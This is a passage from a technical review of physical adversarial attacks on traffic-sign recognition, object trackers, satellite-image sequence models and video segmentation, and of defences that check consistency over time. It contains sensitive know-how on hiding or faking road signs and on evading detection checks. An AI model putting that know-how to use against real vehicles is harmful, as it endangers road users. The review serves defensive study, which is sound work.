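In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, so one car did both.

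The researchers tried to hide the signs with three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. RP2 is the stop-sign attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They ran all three as transfer attacks, designing each sticker once on each of two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The three attacks, two models and five pairings of a car with a sign made 30 combinations, and they ran each combination three times.

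In each run, the car approached the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

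Those papers generally counted single frames from research models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches by real cars. They also had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. The 6.67% rate is imprecise because it rests on only two successes. If the 30 combinations were independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 22%. The low speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the slow approach gave the camera about five times as many chances to detect the sign.

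Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory separately, using ordinary signs. They parked each car, held a sign in view at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. For speed limit signs, the system had remembered the sign if the limit then appeared on the car's display. For stop signs, they checked whether the car kept displaying the sign until it passed that place.

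Three of the four cars remembered the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds, the longest wait tested. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did. The memory may last much longer than a minute, since it appears to end when the car passes the sign's position, not after a fixed time.

### The odds of hiding and faking a sign

Wang and colleagues use this result to estimate an attack's success over a whole approach. They divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the system to detect and memorise a sign. If the system can detect a sign from *d* metres away, the car travels at *v* metres per second, and memorising takes *t* seconds, then *m* = *d*/(*vt*). At 10 metres per second, with a range of 50 metres and a memorising time of one second, *m* is 5.

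Let *x* be the attack's success rate in each stretch, and assume that success in one stretch doesn't affect the odds in another. A hiding attack must succeed in all *m* stretches, so its chance of success is *x* multiplied by itself *m* times:

*P*(hide) = *x*ᵐ

A faking attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, which has a probability of (1 − *x*)ᵐ. Its chance of success is therefore:

*P*(fake) = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

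With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. The next table gives results for other values of *x*.

| Success rate in each of five stretches | Hiding the sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

When the attack's success rate varies with distance, the hiding formula multiplies the rates at each distance. An attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other has an average success rate of 50%, but it would never hide a sign and would always fake one.

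Wang and colleagues measured the three attacks on printed stop signs at distances up to 30 metres, then used the formulas to estimate success over a whole approach at ordinary driving speeds. The transfer results are averages over six research models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
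| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The paper that introduced SIB also contains a faking attack. When the attacker has full knowledge of the model, SIB hides a sign in about three times as many frames as it fakes one. But over a whole approach, faking succeeds an estimated 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%.

These estimates assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely with a persistent perturbation. If failures were fully correlated and *x* were 0.5, hiding and faking would each succeed 50% of the time, instead of 3% and 97% respectively. A sticker that works at all distances can therefore hide a sign much more often than it would under independence, while correlation makes faking less likely to succeed.

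The car tests suggest strong correlation, since each combination worked either in all three runs or in none. RP2's original paper reported a transfer rate of 18.9%, which would give a 0.02% chance of hiding a sign over five stretches if the stretches were independent, yet one version hid the stop sign in all three runs. The 18.9% came from a different target model, so this isn't a clean test of the formula, but it shows that a per-frame average can poorly predict what happens on a particular car.

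Correlation may also explain why RP2's estimate for a whole approach is higher against unfamiliar models than against the model it was designed on. Some of the six models may have missed the sign at almost every distance while others rarely missed it.

Wang and colleagues point out that when an attack changes one speed limit into another, the result depends on whether a new reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, the attack has to work close to the sign; otherwise, it has to work where the car first detects the sign. They did not test which rule the cars follow.

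### Memory or poor transfer

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on commercial cars. In support, their transfer estimates of 11% to 14.5% for a whole approach are much closer to the cars' 6.67% than to the original papers' 51.6%.

The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory. Memory can't explain why the attacks on the first car failed. The stickers probably didn't transfer to its detector, although the scoring may also have counted an attack as failed if the car briefly displayed the stop sign.

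For the other three cars, the cause is unclear because Wang and colleagues could not see what the detectors found in each frame. If a detector recognised the sign in every frame despite the sticker, memory made no difference. If it missed the sign in 80% of frames, memory may be why the attack failed. Repeating the memory test with stickered signs at several distances would help distinguish these cases, because it would measure how often each car detects the sign during a brief view.

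In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like graffiti or logos to people but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. In two commercial cars, the patterns produced a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of drives. The researchers cleared the car's memory after each drive so that one success could not affect the next drive.

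At night, the researchers' fake stop sign fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of frames. They argue that memory would raise this to 100% over a whole approach. At that rate, the probability of fooling the detector at least once in five independent chances is 96%. They did not test the stop sign on a commercial car.

A single false detection also has to come early enough to matter. In Ma and colleagues' driving simulations, their own pattern made the car stop in all ten runs, while SIB's fake stop sign never did. In their outdoor tests, their pattern worked from as far as 30 metres, while SIB's worked only within about 15 metres.

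### The cost of trusting one observation

A system that acts on every detection will respond to false ones too. If it wrongly reports a sign in 1% of observations, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 independent observations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over the 94 usable images of a typical Afghan site, it would be 61%.

Requiring two detections in a row reduces the chance of a false detection over 50 observations to about 0.5%. But it also makes hiding a sign easier, because the attacker can fail on some observations as long as no two failures are consecutive. With five independent observations and a 50% success rate on each, the requirement raises the attacker's chance of hiding a sign from 3% to 41% and lowers the chance of faking one from 97% to 59%.

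In practice, false alarms may not be independent from frame to frame. A round advertisement that resembles a speed-limit sign could trigger a false detection in many consecutive frames. False alarms would then occur at fewer places than the calculation suggests, but requiring two detections in a row would do little to prevent them.

### Object trackers and their shorter memory

Driving systems commonly include a *tracker*, which links detections of the same object across frames and predicts where the object will be next. It remembers objects only briefly. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two settings that control this memory. A tracker starts following an object after detecting it in *H* consecutive frames and drops it after *R* consecutive frames without a match. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, the paper cites recommended values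 of *H* = 6 (0.2 seconds) and *R* = 60 (two seconds).

An attacker would have to hide a car in 60 frames in a row to erase it from this tracker. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack needs a per-frame success rate above 98%. If frames were independent, a 98.3% rate would give only a 36% chance of 60 straight successes, and a 90% chance would require a rate of 99.8%. A persistent patch could need a lower rate if its successes are correlated across frames.

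Jia and colleagues found a way to exploit the tracker's predictions instead:

1. The attacker makes the detector miss the real car and report a false one of similar shape slightly to the side.
2. The false car is close enough for the tracker to treat it as the same object, so the tracker concludes that the car is moving sideways.
3. The attack stops and the detector finds the real car again, but the tracker now expects it somewhere else and doesn't match the two.
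4. The tracker keeps following a car that isn't there for up to *R* frames, while the real car is missing from its output for *H* frames.

A parked car can thus seem to pull out into the road for two seconds, which could cause an emergency stop. A car ahead can seem to move out of the way, but with the recommended settings it is missing for only 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 video clips selected from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three frames on average and worked nearly every time with three. An attack that only hid the car worked at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for *R* frames. These were white-box digital tests with a new perturbation for each frame.

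*ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), presents a printed version. The method first searches for the best place on the vehicle for a patch, then optimises the patch to make the detector report the vehicle in the wrong position. It succeeded in 98.1% of tests on recorded driving data, about four times the rate of Jia and colleagues' method in the same comparison. Jia and colleagues' own paper reports a near-perfect score, which may therefore depend on the choice of clips and settings. With a patch on the back of a real vehicle, the ControlLoc attack succeeded in 77.5% of tests. In simulations of the full driving system, it caused collisions or emergency stops in an average of 81.3% of runs.

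Trackers are better at retaining a stop sign when an attack hides it only some of the time. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often detectors missed them at each distance. A simulator then dropped detections at random at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker and the car's controls. At 25 to 35 mph, none of the five attacks made the car run a stop sign in conditions where it stopped for an unaltered one.

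One of these attacks, RP2, had an average per-frame success rate of about 35% across the four distance ranges within 20 metres. Its overall average of 71% is misleading because it includes five ranges beyond 20 metres, where the detector, YOLOv2, detected no signs even when they were unaltered. RP2's white-box rate of 56.8% in the study of commercial cars has the same problem because it is based on matching measurements.

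SIB's results on YOLOv3 are better evidence that the tracker helped. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, a tracker that drops a sign after six misses in a row has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing it over any given six frames. The simulator made misses independent within each distance range, but a real sticker may cause them to cluster, so the simulations may understate the attacks' success.

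Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best between the distance where the detector first finds the sign and the distance where the car must brake. They also gave more weight to small, distant signs, because an approaching car records more frames of them. With these changes, the car ran the sign in about 70% of trials on average. One attack succeeded in every trial at 35 mph but in only 10% at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. A faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the sticker hides it better.

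If the system has a short memory, the attacker only has to make the tracker drop the sign and then keep the sign hidden until the car is too close to stop, rather than hide it throughout the approach. Most of the commercial cars, however, would have remembered an earlier detection.

Disrupting a tracker with false objects is easier. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked only the detector and measured the effect on four trackers in simulated driving. When they attacked YOLOv3 with a new perturbation for each frame, a combined score for detection and tracking fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. In the worst case, there were almost nine errors for every real object. A single perturbation applied to all frames also reduced tracking accuracy, though generally by less.

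These attacks worked mainly by making the detector report many false objects. With the single perturbation, most of the false objects were birds or chairs, which a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise a tracker. The apparent contradiction with Jia and colleagues arises because the two papers consider attacks with different goals. At the settings Jia and colleagues recommend, a tracker drops a car only after 60 consecutive misses but starts to follow a false object after six consecutive detections.

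## Models that process the whole sequence

A tracker follows fixed rules about when to start following an object and when to drop it. Developers can also train a network on whole sequences, so that it learns how to combine the images from the training data. The model that took the eight-year series of Afghan sites as its input works this way. Such a model can learn patterns that voting on separate predictions can't capture, such as a field turning green every spring. But it also removes a limit on the attacker. With voting, a corrupted image can change only one vote, but in a model that combines the images before deciding, it can change how much all the others count.

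### How information passes between images

A network first turns each image into *features*, lists of numbers that describe things such as edges, textures or signs of a building. A sequence model combines the features from different dates before it assigns a label.

A *recurrent network* reads the images in order and updates a running summary after each one. Suppose the summary is a single number *s*, positive for "helipad" and negative for "park", and the network updates it like this:

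new *s* = 0.7 × old *s* + 0.3 × *x*

Here *x* is the evidence from the latest image. Clean images give *x* = 1, so after a long clean run *s* is about 1. A single attacked image with *x* = −6 lowers *s* to −1.1, and the answer becomes "park". The next two images are clean, but they raise *s* only to −0.47 and then −0.03, so the answer stays "park". The answer returns to "helipad" on the third clean image. With monthly images, one attacked image would cause three months of wrong answers.

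A persistent patch can be much weaker. If it gives *x* = −0.5 in every image, *s* falls to 0.55, 0.24, 0.01 and −0.14, so the answer changes on the fourth patched image. This happens whether nine or ninety clean images came before, because their influence on the summary fades. A majority vote with nine clean images would not have changed until the tenth patched image. Real recurrent networks calculate from the images how much of the old summary to keep, so they may discard it more slowly than this, and an attacker may be able to make them discard it faster.

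*Temporal attention* takes a weighted average of the features, with weights that depend on the images. The network gives each image a relevance score, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. If five images all score 0, each gets a weight of 20%. If a patch raises one image's score to 3, that image's weight becomes *e*³/(*e*³ + 4), or 83%. Attention can also help the defender, since a network may learn to give cloudy or odd-looking images almost no weight. Whether it does this for a patched image depends on its training and on whether the attacker designed the patch to account for attention.

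Networks that compare two dates often use simpler kinds of *feature fusion*. They may subtract one date's features from the other's, multiply them, or concatenate them (place them side by side) for later layers to combine. With multiplication, a feature near zero on either date cancels the same feature on the other.

These designs also change the attacker's objective. Against a single-image classifier, Czaja and colleagues added up one loss per image. Against a network *F* that outputs one set of probabilities for the whole sequence, there is only one loss:

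minimise over *r*: *J*(*F*(*t*₁(*x*₁) ⊕ *t*₁(*r*), …, *tₘ*(*xₘ*) ⊕ *tₘ*(*r*)), ℓ) + λΣᵢ *d*(*tᵢ*(*xᵢ*) ⊕ *tᵢ*(*r*))

The patch can fool the network by working only on the dates that most influence the decision, even if it fails on the rest. But the attacker has to anticipate the whole sequence, including which dates will be cloudy and which earlier images the system will include. Under the single-image objective, an unexpected extra image doesn't change the patch's effect on the others, whereas with a whole-sequence model it can change the result for the entire sequence.

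### Perturbing one date or both

The clearest measurements of how damage spreads between dates come from *semantic change detection*. A model takes two aligned images of a place and predicts, for each pixel, whether the land cover changed and, if so, what it was on each date. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi attacked six such models on four datasets, which cover cities, cropland and dryland at pixel sizes from 10 centimetres to 30 metres.

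The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, or two brightness levels. For each image it could alter, the attacker calculated a separate perturbation in ten steps. These are therefore digital attacks tailored to each observation, and their success rates don't apply to patches on the ground.

The main score counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model gets both the change and the land cover right. Perturbing both images cut the models' scores by 85% to 90%. The best of them, ChangeMamba, fell from 76.0 to 8.3 out of 100. Perturbing only the earlier image cut scores by 60% to 73%, and perturbing only the later one cut them by 53% to 70%.

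In the attack on both dates, the models still found many of the changed areas, and their score for locating change fell by only 23% to 32%. But on three of the four datasets, they gave the wrong land cover for more than 95% of the changes they still detected. An operator who looked only at the outlines of the changed areas could easily miss the wrong labels. An attacker can also target the outlines instead, and Yu and colleagues reduced the score for locating change by 70% to 86% that way.

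The next table shows the average loss on the date that the attacker did not touch.

| Model | How it combines the dates | Loss on the later date, earlier image perturbed | Loss on the earlier date, later image perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGMSNet | Subtraction | 30% | 25% |
| ChangeMamba | Running summary and concatenation | 32% | 27% |
| HRSCD4 | Concatenation | 36% | 35% |
| CPGNet | Subtraction and concatenation | 46% | 41% |
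| BGSNet | Attention and subtraction | 52% | 49% |
| FoBa | Multiplication and concatenation | 59% | 58% |

Part of this damage comes from how the models report results. They show a land-cover label only where they have detected a change, which requires both images. Suppose a field has become a housing estate. A perturbation in the earlier image can make the model classify the field as buildings. The model then reports no change and omits the label "building" from the later date, even if it classified the houses correctly.

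Errors in locating change might explain most of the loss for EGMSNet and ChangeMamba, whose location scores fell by 23% and 28% when both dates were perturbed. They are unlikely to explain FoBa's losses of almost 60%, because its location score fell by only 23%. FoBa multiplies the features from the two dates, which would let corruption in one date's features spread to the other's. But the six models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that multiplication is the cause.

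Leaving one image clean did little to protect the other. The loss on a perturbed date was 82% to 91% when the other image was clean and 84% to 91% when both were perturbed. This is not very surprising, because an image of a housing estate can't show what was there before. Clean images are more useful to a classifier that assigns one lasting label to a site, so the result may be too pessimistic for that task.

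Random noise and small shifts had far less effect. Noise lowered the main score by no more than 0.11% for any model on any dataset. Randomly shifting each image by up to one pixel lowered it by 1% to 3% on average, and by 4% to 8% on the dataset with 30-metre pixels. Models that compare dates pixel by pixel can therefore cope with small registration errors, at least on these datasets. Their tolerance of noise and misalignment is of little use in predicting how they respond to an attack.

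The perturbations also transferred poorly. On average, they reduced the score of the model they were designed for by 88%, but the scores of other models by only 4%. The largest drop in another model came from perturbing BGSNet's input with a perturbation designed on CPGNet. BGSNet's score fell by 27% on average and by 53% on one of the two city datasets. Both models use the same type of network to extract features from each image, so an attacker who knows which public network a system builds on may do much better than the 4% average suggests. Yu and colleagues did not try methods that improve transfer, nor did they let the attacker learn from the target model's outputs.

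### When a patch appears in only one of the two images

The closest published work with patches is *Towards Generalizable Physical Attacks against Remote Sensing Building Change Detection*, by Hao, Dang and Li (2025). As Yu and colleagues describe it, the attacker places a patch that appears only in the later image to fool a model that marks each pixel as showing a building change or not. The study shows that perturbing one of the two images can corrupt the map of building changes. It doesn't cover a patch that appears in both images.

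That distinction can decide whether an attack works. For example, a model might measure the evidence for a building on each date, subtract the earlier value from the later one, and report a new building if the difference is above 0.5. Without an attack, the evidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the difference is 0.8. A patch lowers the evidence by 0.4 wherever it appears.

| Where the patch appears | Earlier evidence | Later evidence | Difference | Result |
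|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither image | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | New building reported |
| Later image only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | New building missed |
| Both images | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | New building reported |

A model that subtracts one date's features from the other's would only partly cancel a patch that is present on both dates. The patch would cancel fully if it had the same effect on both dates, but in a real network its effect depends on what surrounds it, and a building site looks different before and after construction. A model that concatenates the features may not cancel the patch at all.

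The choice of reference image therefore matters. If the operator compares each new image with the previous one, a lasting patch differs between the two images only in the comparison that spans its installation. To hide a building, the attacker would have to install the patch in the same interval in which the building goes up. If the operator instead compares every new image with one old image taken before the patch was installed, the patch appears in only the new image each time and could hide the building for years. However, the fixed reference gives the operator a clean image of the site, and the system might report the patch itself as a change.

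### Corrupting what a video model remembers

Some video models store features from earlier frames and use them to process each new one. In video object segmentation, a user marks an object in the first frame and the model outlines it in all the others. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) designed a single perturbation to add to every frame of any video. It covers the whole frame and changes each pixel value by at most 10/255.

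The models they attacked read their memory by attention. For frame *i*, the calculation is:

*Aᵢ* = softmax(*Fᵢ B*ᵀ) *B* + *Fᵢ*

*Fᵢ* holds the features of the current frame and *B* the stored features. The softmax turns the similarities between them into weights, as in the five-image example above. The places that match the remembered object stand out in *Aᵢ*, and the model outlines the object there. It then stores the result in memory, so it uses any mistake in one frame when it processes the next.

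Earlier attacks mostly tried to make the model draw an empty outline. Shen and colleagues found that the memory could still contain faint traces of the object, which the model could use to recover in later frames. In the first frame, their method pushes the stored features towards what they would be if the user had marked nothing. In later frames, it reduces the variation of *Aᵢ* across the image, so that no place stands out.

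They then applied the perturbation to different parts of each video. The table gives the accuracy, out of 100, of the outlines that SAM3, a recent segmentation model, produced on two standard sets of videos.

| Frames with the perturbation | DAVIS 2017 | YouTube-VOS 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| First frame only | 23.3 | 24.1 |
| All except the first | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| All | 8.4 | 14.0 |

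Perturbing only the first frame lowered the score by about three quarters, because these models permanently keep the features from that frame. A clean first frame gave little protection when all the others were perturbed, with the score almost as low as when every frame was perturbed.

Removing frames or stored features did not help much either. Shen and colleagues kept only every *k*-th frame of each video and found that the attack remained about as effective. With another model, SAM2.1, they randomly deleted features of later frames from the model's memory. The perturbation had reduced this model's score on DAVIS 2017 from 89.0 to 12.1, and deleting 75% of these features raised it only to 18.2. Every frame carried the same perturbation, so the remaining features were corrupted too. More selective ways of managing the memory raised the score to at most 20.7.

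This attack depends less on similar frames than most video attacks do. Shen and colleagues designed the perturbation on one collection of videos, and it also worked on others it had not been fitted to. An intruder who could add a fixed pattern to every file from a satellite might get a similar effect across seasons if the system used this kind of memory. But the attacker needs to know the model fully and control every pixel in the image. The test with missing frames also provides little evidence about gaps of weeks, because even with most frames removed, the remaining ones show the same scene only seconds or minutes apart.

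### Flicker, and defences that use time

Some video attacks shift the colour of a whole frame uniformly. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, varied this shift from one frame to the next. Their main target, I3D, assigns one of 400 human actions to a clip of 90 frames. The attacker chooses a red, green and blue value for each frame, only 270 numbers in all. To make the flicker less noticeable, the method penalises both large shifts and sudden changes between frames.

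| Flicker designed for | Clips misclassified by I3D | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One particular clip | 100% | 1.0% of the brightness range |
| Any clip | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| Any clip, from any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% |

The flicker that works from any starting frame matters most outside the laboratory, because an attacker with a lamp can't know when the system's clip begins. It requires a slightly larger brightness change than the flicker that has to start on time, but a much larger one than the flicker made for a single clip. An average shift of 18% is about 46 brightness levels out of 255. Pony and colleagues also produced the effect in a real scene with a coloured LED bulb. They note that the first white-box attack on action recognition perturbed a few frames to study how damage spreads through recurrent networks.

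A flickering lamp would be useless against satellite images taken weeks apart. Each image would record only the lamp's colour at that moment, so the order of colours would be lost. In daylight, the lamp would also be far too weak to tint a whole site. An attacker could conceivably use a slower method, covering and uncovering a roof between passes to imitate a change in the site's use. This would require repeated visits and knowledge of when the satellite passes over, so the method would lose the main advantages of a persistent patch.

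*Adversarial training* can harden sequence models against some of these attacks. Developers repeatedly attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked inputs. In experiments from 2022 on detectors that combine several frames, this protected against universal perturbations but not against perturbations made for a given sequence. A patch designed for one site falls between these cases, because it has to work on many dates, like a universal perturbation, but the attacker can fit it to one scene.

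More recent tests suggest that processing a sequence gives a model little protection by itself. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 19 video classifiers under a range of attacks that aim for a chosen label. The average success rate ranged from 50% to 77% across the models. UniFormerV2 had the highest accuracy without an attack, 87%, but attacks on it succeeded 69% of the time.

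TAdaFormer was the hardest model to attack, with attacks succeeding 50% of the time. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that it is more resistant because of how it adapts to changes over time, and that how a model combines frames affects resistance more than its size or accuracy does. The evidence for this is thin. Attacks on TAdaFormer ran for an average of 18.9 steps, close to the limit of 20 for white-box attacks, so longer attacks might have succeeded more often. The test also used only 100 videos, which makes differences of a few percentage points between models unreliable.

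Plinskiy and colleagues also tested defences that alter the video before it reaches the model. The table shows the share of videos classified correctly after two of the attacks, averaged over all models. I-FGSM is a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps, and the other is named after its first author, Korhonen.

| Defence | I-FGSM | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.2% |
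| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Shuffling the frames | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 56.0% |
| Rotating the image | 14.0% | 58.0% |

The median made results slightly worse under all seven reported attacks. Like median compositing, it helps mainly against brief disturbances, but these attacks can perturb the whole clip. It also blurs movement that the model may need. Shuffling helped noticeably against Korhonen's attack but hardly at all against the strongest ones. Rotating and cropping worked better than either, probably because they disturb the exact pixel alignment that faint perturbations depend on, as slightly enlarging Athalye's tabby cat did.

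### Images taken weeks apart

Defences that rely on smooth movement are the least likely to work on satellite sequences. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on five video language models, which answer questions about a video after reading a small sample of its frames. The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in the results, compared with 25.4% for the choice of model. VideoPure, a defence built for video, uses the movement between neighbouring frames to clean them together. It did no better than the others, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the gaps between sampled frames. If gaps within a single video defeat it, there is little reason to expect it to work when a field has been ploughed and resown between images.

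Damage can spread from one date to another even when the images differ. The change-detection models were built for differing images, and a faint perturbation on one date still lowered their score on the other by a quarter to more than half. The effect on longer sequences is less clear. One corrupted image out of 96 has less influence than one out of two if the model weights them about equally, but attention could still give it most of the weight. Researchers could test this by perturbing one date at a time in a long series and recording how often the final label changes. They could then paste the same patch into a growing number of the images to find how many dates it must appear on to change the label.

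A persistent patch may also be less effective against a model that reads the whole series than against a single-image classifier. A crop field changes from bare soil to green to yellow over a year, while a painted patch stays the same apart from fading and dirt. A classifier might therefore label every single image as a crop field even though the series looks nothing like one. The attacker could optimise the patch against the whole-series model, but one unchanging pattern would then have to imitate a seasonal cycle using only the changes in the ground around it. An office building looks much the same all year, so that label would probably be an easier target.

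## Checking observations against one another

A majority vote gives the same label whether the images split five to zero or three to two, although a three-to-two split suggests that something is wrong. If the classifier labels a site a helipad in two images and a park in three, either the site has changed or something has confused the classifier. An operator can treat that disagreement as an alarm and have a person decide the label. But a patch that fools the classifier in every image causes no disagreement. To catch it, the check has to compare the images with something the patch doesn't affect.

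### From disagreement to alarm

Suppose a system has an old image of a helipad and receives a new one. A typical check has five steps:

1. **Align the observations.** For satellite images this means registration. In video, a tracker or an estimate of how each pixel has moved does the same job.
2. **Predict what should agree.** A helipad should normally still be a helipad next month, but the grass around it may have changed colour.
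3. **Measure the disagreement.** One common measure takes the probabilities *p* and *q* that the classifier gives each label in the two images and adds up (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) over the labels. If "helipad" falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and "park" rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the total is 0.02. If "helipad" falls to 0.20 and "park" rises to 0.80, it is 2.5.
4. **Compare the result with a threshold.** The operator might choose a level that only 1% of clean pairs exceed. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.
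5. **Respond.** The system sends the case to a person or requests a new image. A new image can settle the matter if the cause was a passing cloud or an altered file, but it will show the same patch if there is one on the ground.

### Comparing video frames

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, compare each video frame with a copy of itself in slightly coarser colours. Coarser colours can disrupt a faint perturbation but should leave the detector's results on a clean frame almost unchanged. They run the YOLOv3 detector on both versions and measure how much the detected objects differ, giving less weight to small ones. The check raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold in three consecutive frames, because the tracker attack by Jia and colleagues needed about three.

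Against a strong white-box attack, accuracy rose from 72% with single frames to 85% with three. Li and Velipasalar's introduction has an "x" where the false-alarm rate should be. They discuss adaptive attacks but did not run one. Their best setting keeps seven of the eight bits in each colour value, which changes the value by at most about one brightness level. A printed patch that still works after being printed and photographed would probably still work after this change.

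*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier frame to predict the current one. It estimates how each pixel has moved, shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, and adds small random shifts. It then runs the same model on the predicted frame and the real one. A faint perturbation depends on exact pixel positions, so it tends to lose its effect in the predicted frame, and the two outputs disagree.

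Xiao and colleagues report the *AUC*, the chance that a check gives a random attacked case a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. When the attacker designed a separate perturbation for each frame, AdvIT's AUC was between 97% and 100% on three tasks. For object detectors, with one earlier frame to compare, the AUC fell from 98% to 84% as the limit on the attacker's changes to pixel values rose from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at the higher limit to 95%.

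Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimises the perturbation to fool the model on both the real and the predicted frames, averaging over 30 random shifts at each step. They report that the detection rate stayed almost the same. But in the formula for this attack, the attacker adjusts only the current frame. The predicted frame takes its pixels from an earlier frame, so the attacker can influence it only by distorting the estimate of movement.

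A persistent patch doesn't have this problem, because it is already in the earlier frame. A patch on the back of a truck moves with the truck, so AdvIT carries it into the predicted frame, where it can fool the model again. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) points out this weakness. For object detectors, AdvIT also compares only the positions of objects, not their labels, so an attack that changed a sign's label without moving its outline would not affect the score. AdvIT can detect an attack but can't repair the video, as *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes.

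### Comparing appearance with movement

Man and colleagues avoid the problem of a patch that appears in every frame by checking how an object moves. Their system, PercepGuard, takes the sequence of boxes that a tracker draws around an object and passes only their positions and sizes to a small recurrent network, which classifies the object without using its appearance. If the detector labels the object a person but the boxes move like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, and on real driving footage it raised false alarms for 5% of objects.

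Patches designed only to turn "car" into "person" almost never evaded PercepGuard. Man and colleagues then tried adaptive patches, which also distort the bounding boxes to look like a person's, for example by making them tall and narrow. In an image 416 pixels wide, PercepGuard still detected 99% of these attacks when the patch was 20 pixels wide, but only 86% when it was 60 pixels wide. The detection rate fell to 42% when the attacker could project a pattern onto most of the scene.

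The check also uses the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, which are meant to make evasion harder. LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance, supplies the relative speed. A person would not keep pace with a car at 30 mph, whatever the shape of the box. The next table shows the results for adaptive patches 60 pixels wide.

| What the attacker controls | Speed data used | Attacks detected |
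|---|---|---|
| Camera | No | 85.7% |
| Camera | Yes | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Yes | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | Yes | 85.3% |
| All three | Yes | 72.7% |

The first row comes from real driving footage and the others from a simulator, so the change of dataset may explain part of the improvement from 85.7% to 99.4%. The comparison behind the drop to 72.7% is fairer because all the rows with speed data use the same simulator. That drop shows that extra sensors help only while the attacker can't manipulate them.

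In road tests, Man and colleagues used a monitor or a projector to display images and patches on the back of a moving vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. The vehicles in the two attacks it missed were moving at only 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. However, the 40-inch monitor could show only the equivalent of the 20-pixel patch, which rarely evaded the check in simulation either. A printed sheet could be larger and much cheaper than a monitor, but it can't change its pattern in every frame, as the design method allows, so a lasting patch might also do worse than these results suggest.

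More recent work combines appearance and movement more closely. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) uses the measure from step 3 to compare the label probabilities based on an object's appearance with those based on its movement. If they differ too much, the system uses the label based on movement. The paper reports a correction accuracy of 92.1% on one driving dataset, falling to 72.4% against adaptive attackers, whose methods included smoothing the object's apparent path. *PhySense* also checks how objects relate to one another.

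A helipad doesn't move, so these methods can't check it directly. For a crop field, the seasonal change in colour could take the place of movement.

### Comparing cameras and tasks

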